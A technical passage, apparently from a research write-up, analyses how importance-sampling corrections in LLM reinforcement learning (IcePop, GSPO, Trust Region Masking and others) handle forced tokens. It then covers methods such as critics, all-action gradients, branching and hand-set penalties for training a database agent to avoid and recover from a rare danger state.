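IcePop removes tokens on which the trainer and the sampler disagree too much. *InftyThink+* (2026), which uses the method for long chains of reasoning, gives the rule as

$$w_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } \alpha \le r_t \le \beta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report that introduced IcePop, uses a band from 0.5 to 5. In tests on a small model, both IcePop and TIS kept training stable, and IcePop masked only one or two tokens in a thousand. A narrower band from 0.5 to 2 destabilised training immediately.

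A forced "enter" falls below IcePop's band and gets a weight of zero. For this single-token entry, IcePop therefore gives the same gradient as deliberate masking. The continuation keeps its full weight, and the agent learns to stop. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in ordinary training, too, IcePop mainly masks tokens with ratios below 0.5, whereas TIS acts on ratios above 2.

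When the forced text is longer, this accidental masking covers only some of its tokens. If the developer forces the whole twenty-token request for database access and records every token with a probability of 1, IcePop drops the decisive token and keeps the nineteen routine ones at a weight of 0.9. Every forced rollout in the mixed group has a negative advantage, so the update discourages the routine wording but not the decision to request access. Some of that wording probably also appears in harmless tool calls.

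verl also offers rejection of single tokens, which looks equivalent to IcePop but can scale the update differently. According to Li's guide, rejection edits the response mask, the list of tokens that count in the loss. IcePop only sets the token's weight to zero. A forced token that IcePop drops therefore still counts towards the length if the code divides by the number of unmasked tokens.

### Rules for the whole rollout

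Several rules compute one ratio for the entire rollout. One forced token then affects everything the agent does afterwards, including its recovery.

The simplest version multiplies all the token ratios. In the example, the product is 0.001, which a cap of 2 leaves unchanged. Applying that weight to the whole continuation cancels the extra training on stopping.

Sequence rejection instead keeps a rollout only if the product of its importance ratios lies within a band, such as 0.5 to 2. The forced rollout falls outside the band, so both the entry and the recovery are removed from the batch. This may surprise a developer who sets only a threshold of 2 in verl, which by default also uses the reciprocal, 0.5, as a lower bound.

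Products also treat long rollouts differently from short ones. In an example from Li's *Mathematical Formulations*, every token has a ratio of 1.1. Ten such tokens give a product of 2.6, and a hundred give about 13,780, so a fixed limit would reject long answers even if each step differed no more than in short ones. Geometric sequence masking therefore takes the average ratio per token,

$$\bar r = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)^{1/T} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log r_t\Big),$$

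and keeps the rollout only if $\bar r$ lies in a narrow band, typically 0.999 to 1.001.

A 200-token rollout with one forced "enter" has a geometric mean ratio of $0.001^{1/200} \approx 0.966$. It fails because this is about 34 times as far from 1 as the band allows. A 200-token rollout whose prefix has 50 forced tokens with a probability of 0.01 each also fails, with a mean ratio of $0.01^{50/200} \approx 0.32$.

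A long continuation can dilute the forced token enough for the sample to pass the filter. With one forced "enter", the continuation must be about 6,900 tokens long. If recoveries end early and deletions run longer, the filter may keep the deletions and reject the recoveries.

GSPO uses the same average ratio but applies PPO's minimum to it. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does. The clipping range in its experiments was 0.9997 to 1.0004. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, GSPO learned more efficiently than GRPO, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Unlike GRPO, it also trained normally without replaying the choice of experts.

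GSPO applies PPO's asymmetric clipping to the whole response. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) explains that when the ratio is below the clipping range, a response with a positive advantage keeps its gradient and one with a negative advantage loses it. Among the forced rollouts, the three recoveries therefore stay in the batch with a weight of 0.966, and the seven deletions drop out.

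The weights on "enter" now add up to 3 × 0.35 × 0.966 = 1.01, compared with 0.00105 under PPO clipping, so the push towards entering is nearly a thousand times as large. Without the deletions, the average gradient for "stop" falls from 0.105 to 0.071, so the agent also learns less about stopping. In the mixed group, where even recoveries have negative advantages, the agent learns nothing from the forced rollouts because GSPO removes them all. A forced rollout would need to be about 23,000 tokens long for a single "enter" to fall within GSPO's range.

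Trust Region Masking, the method of Li, Liu and colleagues, compares full probability distributions instead of the ratios of the tokens in the text. It drops a rollout if, at any position, the KL divergence between the sampler's distribution and the current policy's exceeds a limit $\delta$:

$$\text{keep the rollout only if}\quad \max_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(b(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \le \delta.$$

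Whether a rollout with a forced token is rejected depends on which distribution the sampler stored. If it stored one with all the probability on "enter", the divergence is log(1/0.001) ≈ 6.9, which is above any sensible limit, so the rollout is rejected. If it stored the model's ordinary distribution, the divergence is about zero and the rollout is kept, however unlikely the forced token was.

The method aims to guarantee that each update improves the policy. For 4,096 tokens and a largest divergence of 0.0001, the classical bound on the error in the estimated improvement is 1,677, which is too large to be useful when the highest reward is 1. Li, Liu and colleagues lower it to 8.2, or 4.1 with extra information about the policies, but both values are still above 1. Their bound falls to about 0.8 only if the largest divergence and the total divergence over the rollout are both ten times smaller.

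They also argue that dropping single tokens from the loss cannot restore the guarantee, because it does not bring the two policies closer. This objection is fair when the aim is to optimize the original objective, but it doesn't apply to deliberately masking a forced prefix, which has a different objective.

### Accepting some tokens at full weight

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) introduces selective importance sampling, which uses a random test to decide which tokens need a ratio. Let $M_t$ be the largest ratio of any token in the vocabulary at position $t$. The code accepts the actual token with probability $r_t/M_t$ and gives it a weight of 1; otherwise the token keeps its ratio. The code searches only the ten most likely tokens for $M_t$, which adds about 1% to the time per training step.

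If "enter" has a recorded probability of one, every alternative has a recorded probability of zero. $M_t$ is then infinite over the full vocabulary, the test never accepts "enter", and the token keeps its weight of 0.001.

The method is biased in the half-forced case. "Enter" has a ratio of 0.002 and $M_t$ is 2, so the test accepts it one time in a thousand. Its average weight is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.002, or about 0.003, instead of 0.002. The test always accepts "stay out", whose weight falls from 2 to 1. Entering therefore counts three times as much as it should relative to staying out. The bias arises because the test changes the distribution of the rejected tokens, so the ordinary ratio is the wrong weight for them. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that giving accepted tokens a weight of 1 adds no bias, but they prove only that accepted tokens follow the current policy's distribution.

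The bias is small when all ratios are close to 1, and the method worked well in such training. Li, Li and colleagues compared several rules on four mathematics benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO averaged 49.05, GSPO 52.44 and CISPO 54.44. Selective importance sampling raised GRPO's average to 52.59, and reached 55.14 when combined with DAPO's clipping range. Although GSPO scored higher than GRPO on these benchmarks, the forced token did worse under GSPO than under GRPO's clipping, so a rule's ranking on ordinary data does not reliably predict its effect on forced data.

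### The rules compared

The table shows the weights in a 200-token rollout whose first token is a forced "enter" with a ratio of 0.001. A weight of 1 means the token is treated normally.

| Rule | Weight on "enter" | Weight on the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| TIS, cap of 2 | 0.001 | 1 |
| PPO clipping, 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.001 after a recovery, 0 after a deletion | 1 |
| CISPO, lower limit of zero | 0.001 | 1 |
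| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Selective importance sampling | 0.001 | 1 |
| Product of ratios, cap of 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Sequence rejection, 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric sequence masking, 0.999 to 1.001 | 0 | 0 |
| GSPO, 0.9997 to 1.0004 | 0.966 after a recovery, 0 after a deletion | 0.966 after a recovery, 0 after a deletion |
| Trust Region Masking, forcing included in the stored distribution | 0 | 0 |

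If the developer masks "enter" in the loss but leaves it in the ratio of the whole rollout, the middle column becomes zero and the last column doesn't change. GSPO would still discard the deletions, and sequence rejection would still discard everything.

### When the recorded ratio is 1

None of these rules truncates, clips or rejects the forced "enter" at the first update if the record contains the policy's own probability for it, 0.001. The ratio is then 1, which is below every cap and inside every band, so every weight in the table becomes 1. PPO's two terms are equal, GSPO's average ratio is 1, and selective importance sampling accepts the token. The two distributions that Trust Region Masking compares also match.

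The forced token then has the same effect as in training without any correction, including the oversized push against entering in mixed groups.

PPO clipping limits the effect of repeated updates on one batch. Once the probability of "enter" has fallen from 0.001 to below 0.0008, the ratio is below 0.8 and clipping blocks further negative updates on that token. The next batch starts with a ratio of 1. If each batch lowers the probability by the full 20%, it falls by about a factor of ten in ten batches.

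### Which corrections matched a sampler without the gap

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* provides the strongest test of these rules on accidental gaps between the sampler and the trainer. It compares how closely training with each correction follows a GRPO run that uses VeXact, a sampler that matches the trainer exactly.

Two corrections used only sequence rejection. Both gave each token a score of $k(r) = r - 1 - \log r$, the same form as TRL's KL penalty, and dropped the rollout if the total exceeded a threshold. Rejection worked better when $r$ was the correction ratio $c_t$, which measures only the gap between the engines, than when it was the ratio of the current policy to the sampler, which also includes the policy's changes during training.

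The closest match combined rejection based on $c_t$ with TIS at a cap of 2. Multiplying PPO's ratio by $c_t$ makes the sampler's probability the denominator again, and rejection removes rollouts in which many small differences have added up. Replacing $k(r)$ with $-\log r$ made little difference. The evidence comes only from training curves for one small model on mathematics.

For forced rollouts, this combination is among the worst choices. A ratio of 0.001 has a score of 5.9, which is still about 0.03 when averaged over 200 tokens. The threshold in the experiments was 0.001, so the code would reject every forced rollout, including every recovery. If the recorded probability were the policy's own, the score would be zero and the forced token would stay in the loss at full weight. A developer who adds forcing to a well-tuned training run could get either result without changing the correction.

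### Keeping forced tokens out of the ratios

The code that inserts a forced token should mark it explicitly, because the size of the ratio doesn't show whether a token was forced. A ratio of 0.001 may come from forcing or from a numerical fault, and a token that the policy never sampled may still have a ratio of 1.

The training code can then leave marked tokens out of the products, averages and rejection tests, and apply the usual rules to the tokens that the policy sampled. In the example, the remaining 199 tokens have a ratio of 1, so every rule keeps the continuation at full weight. The rules can still act on a later token if the sampler and trainer disagree badly on it. verl's formulas use only the valid tokens of a response, so setting the response mask to zero for forced tokens should exclude them, provided the code does this before computing the corrections.

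A developer may still want the forced token in the loss, with its true importance ratio or some other chosen weight. The code should apply that weight separately, after the automatic rules, because PPO clipping or a two-sided band may otherwise change or remove it.

Warnings based on ratios are a poor substitute for marking forced tokens. The example code in Li's guide raises an alarm if the average weight is below 0.5 or above 2, if the effective sample size is below 0.3, or if the average log-probability gap exceeds 0.1. If half of the rollouts begin with a forced "enter" recorded with probability 1, the average weight per rollout is 0.5005, the effective sample size is 0.50 and the average gap over all tokens is 0.017, so none of the alarms is triggered. With 50 forced tokens of probability 0.01 in those rollouts, the gap rises to 0.58 and triggers an alarm, but someone reading the message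 would suspect a fault in the engines.

A developer can test whether the separation works by changing the recorded probability of a masked forced token from 1 to 0.001 and running the same batch again. The loss, the set of rejected rollouts and the ratio statistics should stay exactly the same.

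## How can the policy learn to stay out of a danger state it was forced into?

When forced tokens are out of the loss and the ratios, the database agent learns to stop but gets no direct gradient for the decision to enter. That gradient depends on how much worse entering is than staying out:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = p(1-p)\big[Q(\text{enter}) - Q(\text{stay out})\big] = 0.001 \times 0.999 \times (0.15 - 1) \approx -0.00085.$$

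Ordinary rollouts measure the value of staying out, because nearly all of them stay out. Forced rollouts measure the value of entering. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, adding a token to a text leads to a known next state, so the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows. Entering brings no immediate reward, so the mean return of the forced rollouts is the value of entering. (If the server's replies vary, the average has to cover that variation too.)

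Nine forced rollouts are enough to measure the value of entering the database. Returns inside it have a standard deviation of 0.23, so the standard error is about 0.08, small next to a gap of 0.85. Ordinary sampling would take about 9,000 rollouts to produce nine entries. Once the value is measured, the training code needs a way to apply it to the entry decision.

### Critics and group baselines

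The policy can learn to avoid the state through PPO's critic. Suppose a developer trains the critic on the returns of forced rollouts until it predicts 0.15 for the state just after "enter". When the policy later enters without being forced, the one-step advantage of that token is 0.15 − 0.999, or about −0.85, whether the agent then stops or deletes data. "Stop" gets its correct advantage of +0.35 instead of the −0.5 that a group baseline would give it. Without forced rollouts, the critic would have only about one entry per thousand rollouts to learn from and might still predict 0.999 inside the database. Entering would then get an advantage near zero, and only the deletion would be penalized.

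The critic's prediction for the state before the decision should come from free rollouts only. Otherwise, free rollouts that stay out get an inflated advantage, as they do in mixed groups.

GRPO has no such channel. Training the entry decision requires the forced group's mean return, 0.15, but the code subtracts this mean from the group's returns and then discards it. Some critic-free methods compare steps that different rollouts took from the same state. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that these methods score each step by the later return of its own rollout, so evidence from other rollouts at a shared later state does not affect the earlier step's score. A developer could add the missing channel to GRPO by storing the forced group's mean and using it as the value of the danger state whenever the policy enters that state unaided.

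Even an exact critic provides a signal against entering the danger state only when a rollout enters it. Estimating the gradient for "enter" with a standard error of 10% takes about 107,000 ordinary rollouts with raw returns and about 100,000 with an exact critic, because almost all of the noise comes from variation in the number of entries per batch.

### The gradient without sampling the entry

The policy gradient at a state is a sum over every action the policy might take there. Ordinary training samples one action and lets the sum emerge over many rollouts. An all-action gradient calculates the terms directly:

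$$\sum_a Q(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) gives the derivative needed to evaluate this sum, the change in one token's probability when another token's logit changes:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial z_k} = \pi(a)\big(\mathbb{1}[a = k] - \pi(k)\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[a=k]$ is 1 if $a$ and $k$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Substituting this into the sum leaves $\pi(k)\,(Q(s,k) - V(s))$ for the logit of token $k$. For "enter", that is 0.001 × (0.15 − 0.99915), or −0.00085. This is the true gradient, and it can be computed even if no rollout enters without being forced.

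A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and the developer has measured the value of only one. A workable compromise calculates the term for "enter" and leaves the other tokens to ordinary sampling. At the entry decision in each free rollout, the code adds the loss

$$-\,\pi_\theta(\text{enter} \mid s)\,\big(\hat Q(\text{enter}) - \hat V(s)\big),$$

and treats the two estimated values as constants. If a free rollout does sample "enter", the code masks that token so that it doesn't count twice. The baseline $\hat V(s)$ must be the value before the decision, about 0.999, and not the forced group's mean.

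If the policy enters the danger state through a twenty-token tool call, the term should apply to the token that determines whether the policy makes the call, so that it also covers other wordings of the call.

*SWE-OPD* (2026) derives a similar equality for distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. With exact importance ratios, the gradient from sampled tokens equals, on average, the sum over the full vocabulary, but a sum over only the most likely tokens does not. Distillation can compute the full sum because the teacher scores every token in one pass. In reinforcement learning, estimating each token's value requires separate continuations, and a shortlist of likely tokens could easily leave out "enter".

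The table gives the number of rollouts each method needs to estimate the gradient for "enter" with a standard error of 10%, assuming the value of the start is known.

| Method | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 107,000 |
| Ordinary sampling with an exact critic | 100,000 |
| Temperature 2 at the entry decision, with importance ratios | 3,400 |
| Entry forced in half of the rollouts, with importance ratios | 114 |
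| All-action term, with the value of entering from forced rollouts | 8 |

All five estimate the same small number. The all-action term makes the push against entering the danger state reliable, but halving the chance of entering it still takes about 1,200 steps at a learning rate of 1.

The measured value also goes out of date as the agent learns to stop. Once it stops 95% of the time, entering the danger state is worth 0.475, and the gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.525. A developer who kept using the old value of 0.15 would overstate the penalty by about 60%. The forced rollouts that train the agent to stop also provide the new value. If a successful recovery earned the full reward of 1, however, the gap would shrink towards zero, and none of these methods would then discourage entry.

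### Branching from intermediate states

Researchers have tried value estimates of this kind on language models, mostly in mathematics. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) replaces PPO's critic with side rollouts. At each step of a solution, the current policy writes nine new continuations, and their mean return estimates the value at that point. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. The policy doesn't train on the side rollouts.

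The method beat PPO and GRPO on two mathematics datasets with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger one, but training needed far fewer updates. The method reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds of the time with the larger one.

Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from one state and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best of them. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Yet its explained variance, the standard measure of a critic's quality, looked healthy at between 0.7 and 0.9. A developer who wants to use a critic to discourage entry should therefore check it directly on pairs of states before and after an entry. The drop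 from 0.999 to 0.15 is much larger than most differences between steps in a proof, so it may be easier to learn.

A later paper, *TPPO* (2026), trains the value function differently to try to assign credit better without extra rollouts. It also describes SPPO, which treats the whole response as a single action and learns one value for it. SPPO's critic can't discourage entry in the way described here, because it has no separate values for the states before and after "enter".

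Only one task in a thousand reaches the danger state, so side rollouts from states that the policy reaches by itself would seldom measure the value of entering. Sampling more actions at the decision hardly helps. *Back to the Definition* (2026) describes drawing extra next steps from the same prefix, so that an action's value and its baseline refer to the same state, but eight such draws would include "enter" only 0.8% of the time. The developer therefore has to append "enter" by hand and then let the policy continue.

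The same paper warns against comparing each step with the same-numbered step in other rollouts, although this takes less compute. For the database agent, this would discourage stopping, because it would compare "stop", worth 0.5, with routine work outside the database, worth 1.

Branching avoids repeating the prefix for every continuation. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) compares $K$ separate rollouts, which require $K(C_p + C_c)$ compute, with $K$ branches from one prefix, which require $C_p + K C_c$. Here $C_p$ is the compute for the prefix and $C_c$ is the compute for one continuation. With a 2,000-token prefix and nine 500-token continuations, branching reduces the total from 22,500 tokens to 6,500, although the paper calls this saving idealised.

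Branching is harder with agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that actions such as sending an email or deleting a file are irreversible, so developers can't run repeated rollouts from one state unless they can restore the sandbox. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cautions that even for plain text, feeding a prefix back into a model can differ from resuming the original computation. The estimate is unbiased only for the sampling procedure used, so the survey recommends reporting how much repeated replays of the same state vary.

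### Where to stop forcing

Another option is to end the forced text before the entry step and let the policy choose whether to enter. The ordinary update then covers "enter" and everything after it, without a critic or an extra term. But this doesn't help in the database example, because the agent enters in only one of a thousand runs from the start of the task.

The policy can learn to stay out of the danger state more easily if some earlier situation makes entry more likely. Suppose the agent enters only after a backup has failed. Backups fail in 2% of tasks, and the agent enters after 5% of those failures, so the overall entry rate is still 0.001. If the developer starts rollouts just after a failed backup, about a third of groups of eight contain an entry, compared with 0.8% before. The average gradient on the entry logit after a failed backup is then −0.05 × 0.95 × 0.85, or −0.040 per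 rollout, which is 50 times the average from ordinary rollouts.

If the developer doesn't know which step led to the danger state, side rollouts can locate it. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a mathematics solution barely change the chance of success. In the hard problems that Setlur and colleagues examined, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, then jumped. Entering the database causes a similarly sharp drop. If a run of 200 steps has one such drop, a binary search can find it by testing about eight prefixes, or 72 side rollouts at nine per prefix.

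Safety testing also has to find situations in which an agent is likely to fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict failure from the starting conditions of an episode. Their simulated humanoid fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, too rarely to train the predictor, so they used data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. Random testing needed 3,100 times as many episodes as testing guided by the predictor to find a fall, and 198 times as many to find a crash in simulated driving.

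A developer could similarly use early checkpoints of the database agent to learn which tasks lead it into the danger state. As Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, this relies on earlier versions failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. They mention feeding the failures back into training, but their experiments concern evaluation.

Current methods for choosing branch points may favour the wrong side of the entry step. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAIL, which learns where to branch an agent's rollouts, how many branches to create and at what temperature, to increase the variance of rewards within a group. On operating-system and database tasks from the AgentBench benchmark, RAIL achieved higher success rates than uniform GRPO with a similar or smaller number of rollouts.

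In the running example, the variance of the return is 0.0525 inside the database and 0.00077 at the start, so choosing branch points by reward variance would strongly favour points inside. RAIL's warm-up phase chooses points where the policy is most uncertain, and the policy is far more uncertain about whether to stop or delete than about whether to enter. Either rule would therefore concentrate on recovery, even though one of RAIL's stated aims is to branch before early errors become irreversible. A developer who wants to train the entry decision should explicitly choose that point for branching.

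### Rare events in earlier reinforcement learning

The older literature on rare events mostly concerns accidents that the environment causes. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) assumes that an event such as a broken network link occurs independently of the agent's action and that its true probability is known. The simulator produces the event more often than it would really occur, and importance weights correct the estimated value of a fixed policy. In a telecommunications example, the algorithm raised each link's failure rate from once every 1,460 days to about once every 54, and its estimates settled much faster than with ordinary learning.

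Their method samples a rare event in proportion to its contribution to the expected return. This works well when the event brings a large reward or penalty, but it would work badly for the database agent. Entries into the danger state contribute 0.001 × 0.15 to an expected return of about 1, so the method would make them even rarer. If the developer instead measured losses relative to a perfect return of 1, entries would account for all of the loss, and the method would force them at the maximum allowed rate.

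*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) used the idea to train a policy. In one test, an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and in 1% of episodes the landscape shifts and all penalties grow a thousandfold. OFFER learns how often to simulate the rare landscape by minimising the variance of the policy gradient, and weights each episode to keep the gradient correct. It came to simulate the rare landscape in about 80% of episodes and learned to handle it, while ordinary policy-gradient training made almost no progress on the overall objective.

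*FIRE* (2022) applies similar weights to Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, to prepare an edge-computing system for server failures. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) learns sampling probabilities that depend on the current state, but uses them to estimate how often a policy fails.

In the settings studied by Frank and colleagues and by Ciosek and Whiteson, the policy doesn't cause the rare event. The true gradient therefore has no term for the event's probability, and the agent needs to learn only how to cope with the event. A forced entry into the database, however, replaces a choice that the policy normally makes. Their results support practising in rare states but don't show how to assign blame to the step that led there.

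*Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021) addresses the difficulty of learning from rare outcomes more directly. It compares PPO with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that scores whole policies, on a task where an agent occasionally meets a partner worth cooperating with. The two performed similarly when such partners were always available, but PPO did much worse as they became rarer. Standard CMA-ES can't be used on a language model with billions of weights because it stores a number for every pair of parameters.

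### A penalty set by hand

The developer can also keep the forced "enter" in the loss with a fixed negative weight $-c$ instead of an advantage. Each forced rollout then pushes the entry logit by $-c(1-p)$. If every rollout is forced, $c = 0.00085$ matches the true gradient, and a larger $c$ penalizes entry more heavily.

Like other negative updates on forced tokens, this push doesn't fade as entry becomes rarer. With $c = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 1, a thousand steps cut the chance of entering from 0.001 to about one in 22 million. Penalising the probability itself avoids this, because the loss $c\,\pi_\theta(\text{enter} \mid s)$ pushes the logit by $-c\,p(1-p)$, which fades as the chance of entering, $p$, falls. With $c = 0.85$, this loss is the all-action term again, and halving the chance of entering from 0.001 takes about 1,200 steps. With $c = 85$, it takes about 12.

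A fixed penalty also applies whether or not the task required access. Suppose entering the database is worth 0.9 on a repair job and staying out is worth 0.2. The measured values then encourage entry, but the fixed penalty still discourages it. The penalty makes sense when no legitimate task needs the action, or when the developer doesn't trust the reward to reflect the harm.

### Amplified practice as a higher cost

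Masked forcing gives "stop" a gradient of 0.105 per forced rollout, a thousand times its true gradient. Ordinary training would give the same 0.105 if the losses inside the database were a thousand times larger (500 for entering and stopping and 1,000 for entering and deleting, instead of 0.5 and 1). Full-strength training in a rare state therefore trains the choices made there as if their outcomes were much worse than they are.

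That claim is defensible if the stated reward understates the harm. In the example, the penalty for deleting production data is only as large as the reward for one successful maintenance task, which few companies would accept. Uesato and colleagues describe a carmaker for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. Ciosek and Whiteson wrote the thousandfold penalty into the reward and used importance weights to correct for the sampling, so their reward reflects how much the rare event matters.

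Forcing with a mask leaves the multiplier implicit, and the multiplier changes during training. If a share $f$ of rollouts starts inside the database and the agent enters on its own with probability $p$, the multiplier is $f/p$. With half of the rollouts forced, it is 500 at first, when the agent enters once in 1,000 tasks, and 5,000 once the agent enters only once in 10,000. A developer who thinks the harm is $k$ times the penalty in the reward can hold the multiplier at $k$ by weighting the forced continuations by $kp/f$. For $k = 50$, that weight falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as the agent learns to stay out.

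Masked forcing increases the losses only for decisions inside the database, but the decision to enter should reflect the larger losses too. If every loss inside the database is a thousand times larger, the gradient for "enter" changes from −0.00085 to −0.85. If only deletion is worse than stated, so that stopping still loses 0.5 and deleting loses 500.5, the gradient is −0.35. The developer can account for this by increasing $c$ in the penalty on the probability of entering, to about 850 in the first case and 350 in the second.

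The difference can reverse the effect of training when the decisions share weights. In the earlier example, a single number $w$ moved the logits of both "enter" and "stop". Masked forcing alone gives $w$ a gradient of +0.105, so the policy enters more often. If the higher penalty applies to both decisions, the gradient is −0.85 + 0.105, or about −0.74, and the policy enters less often.
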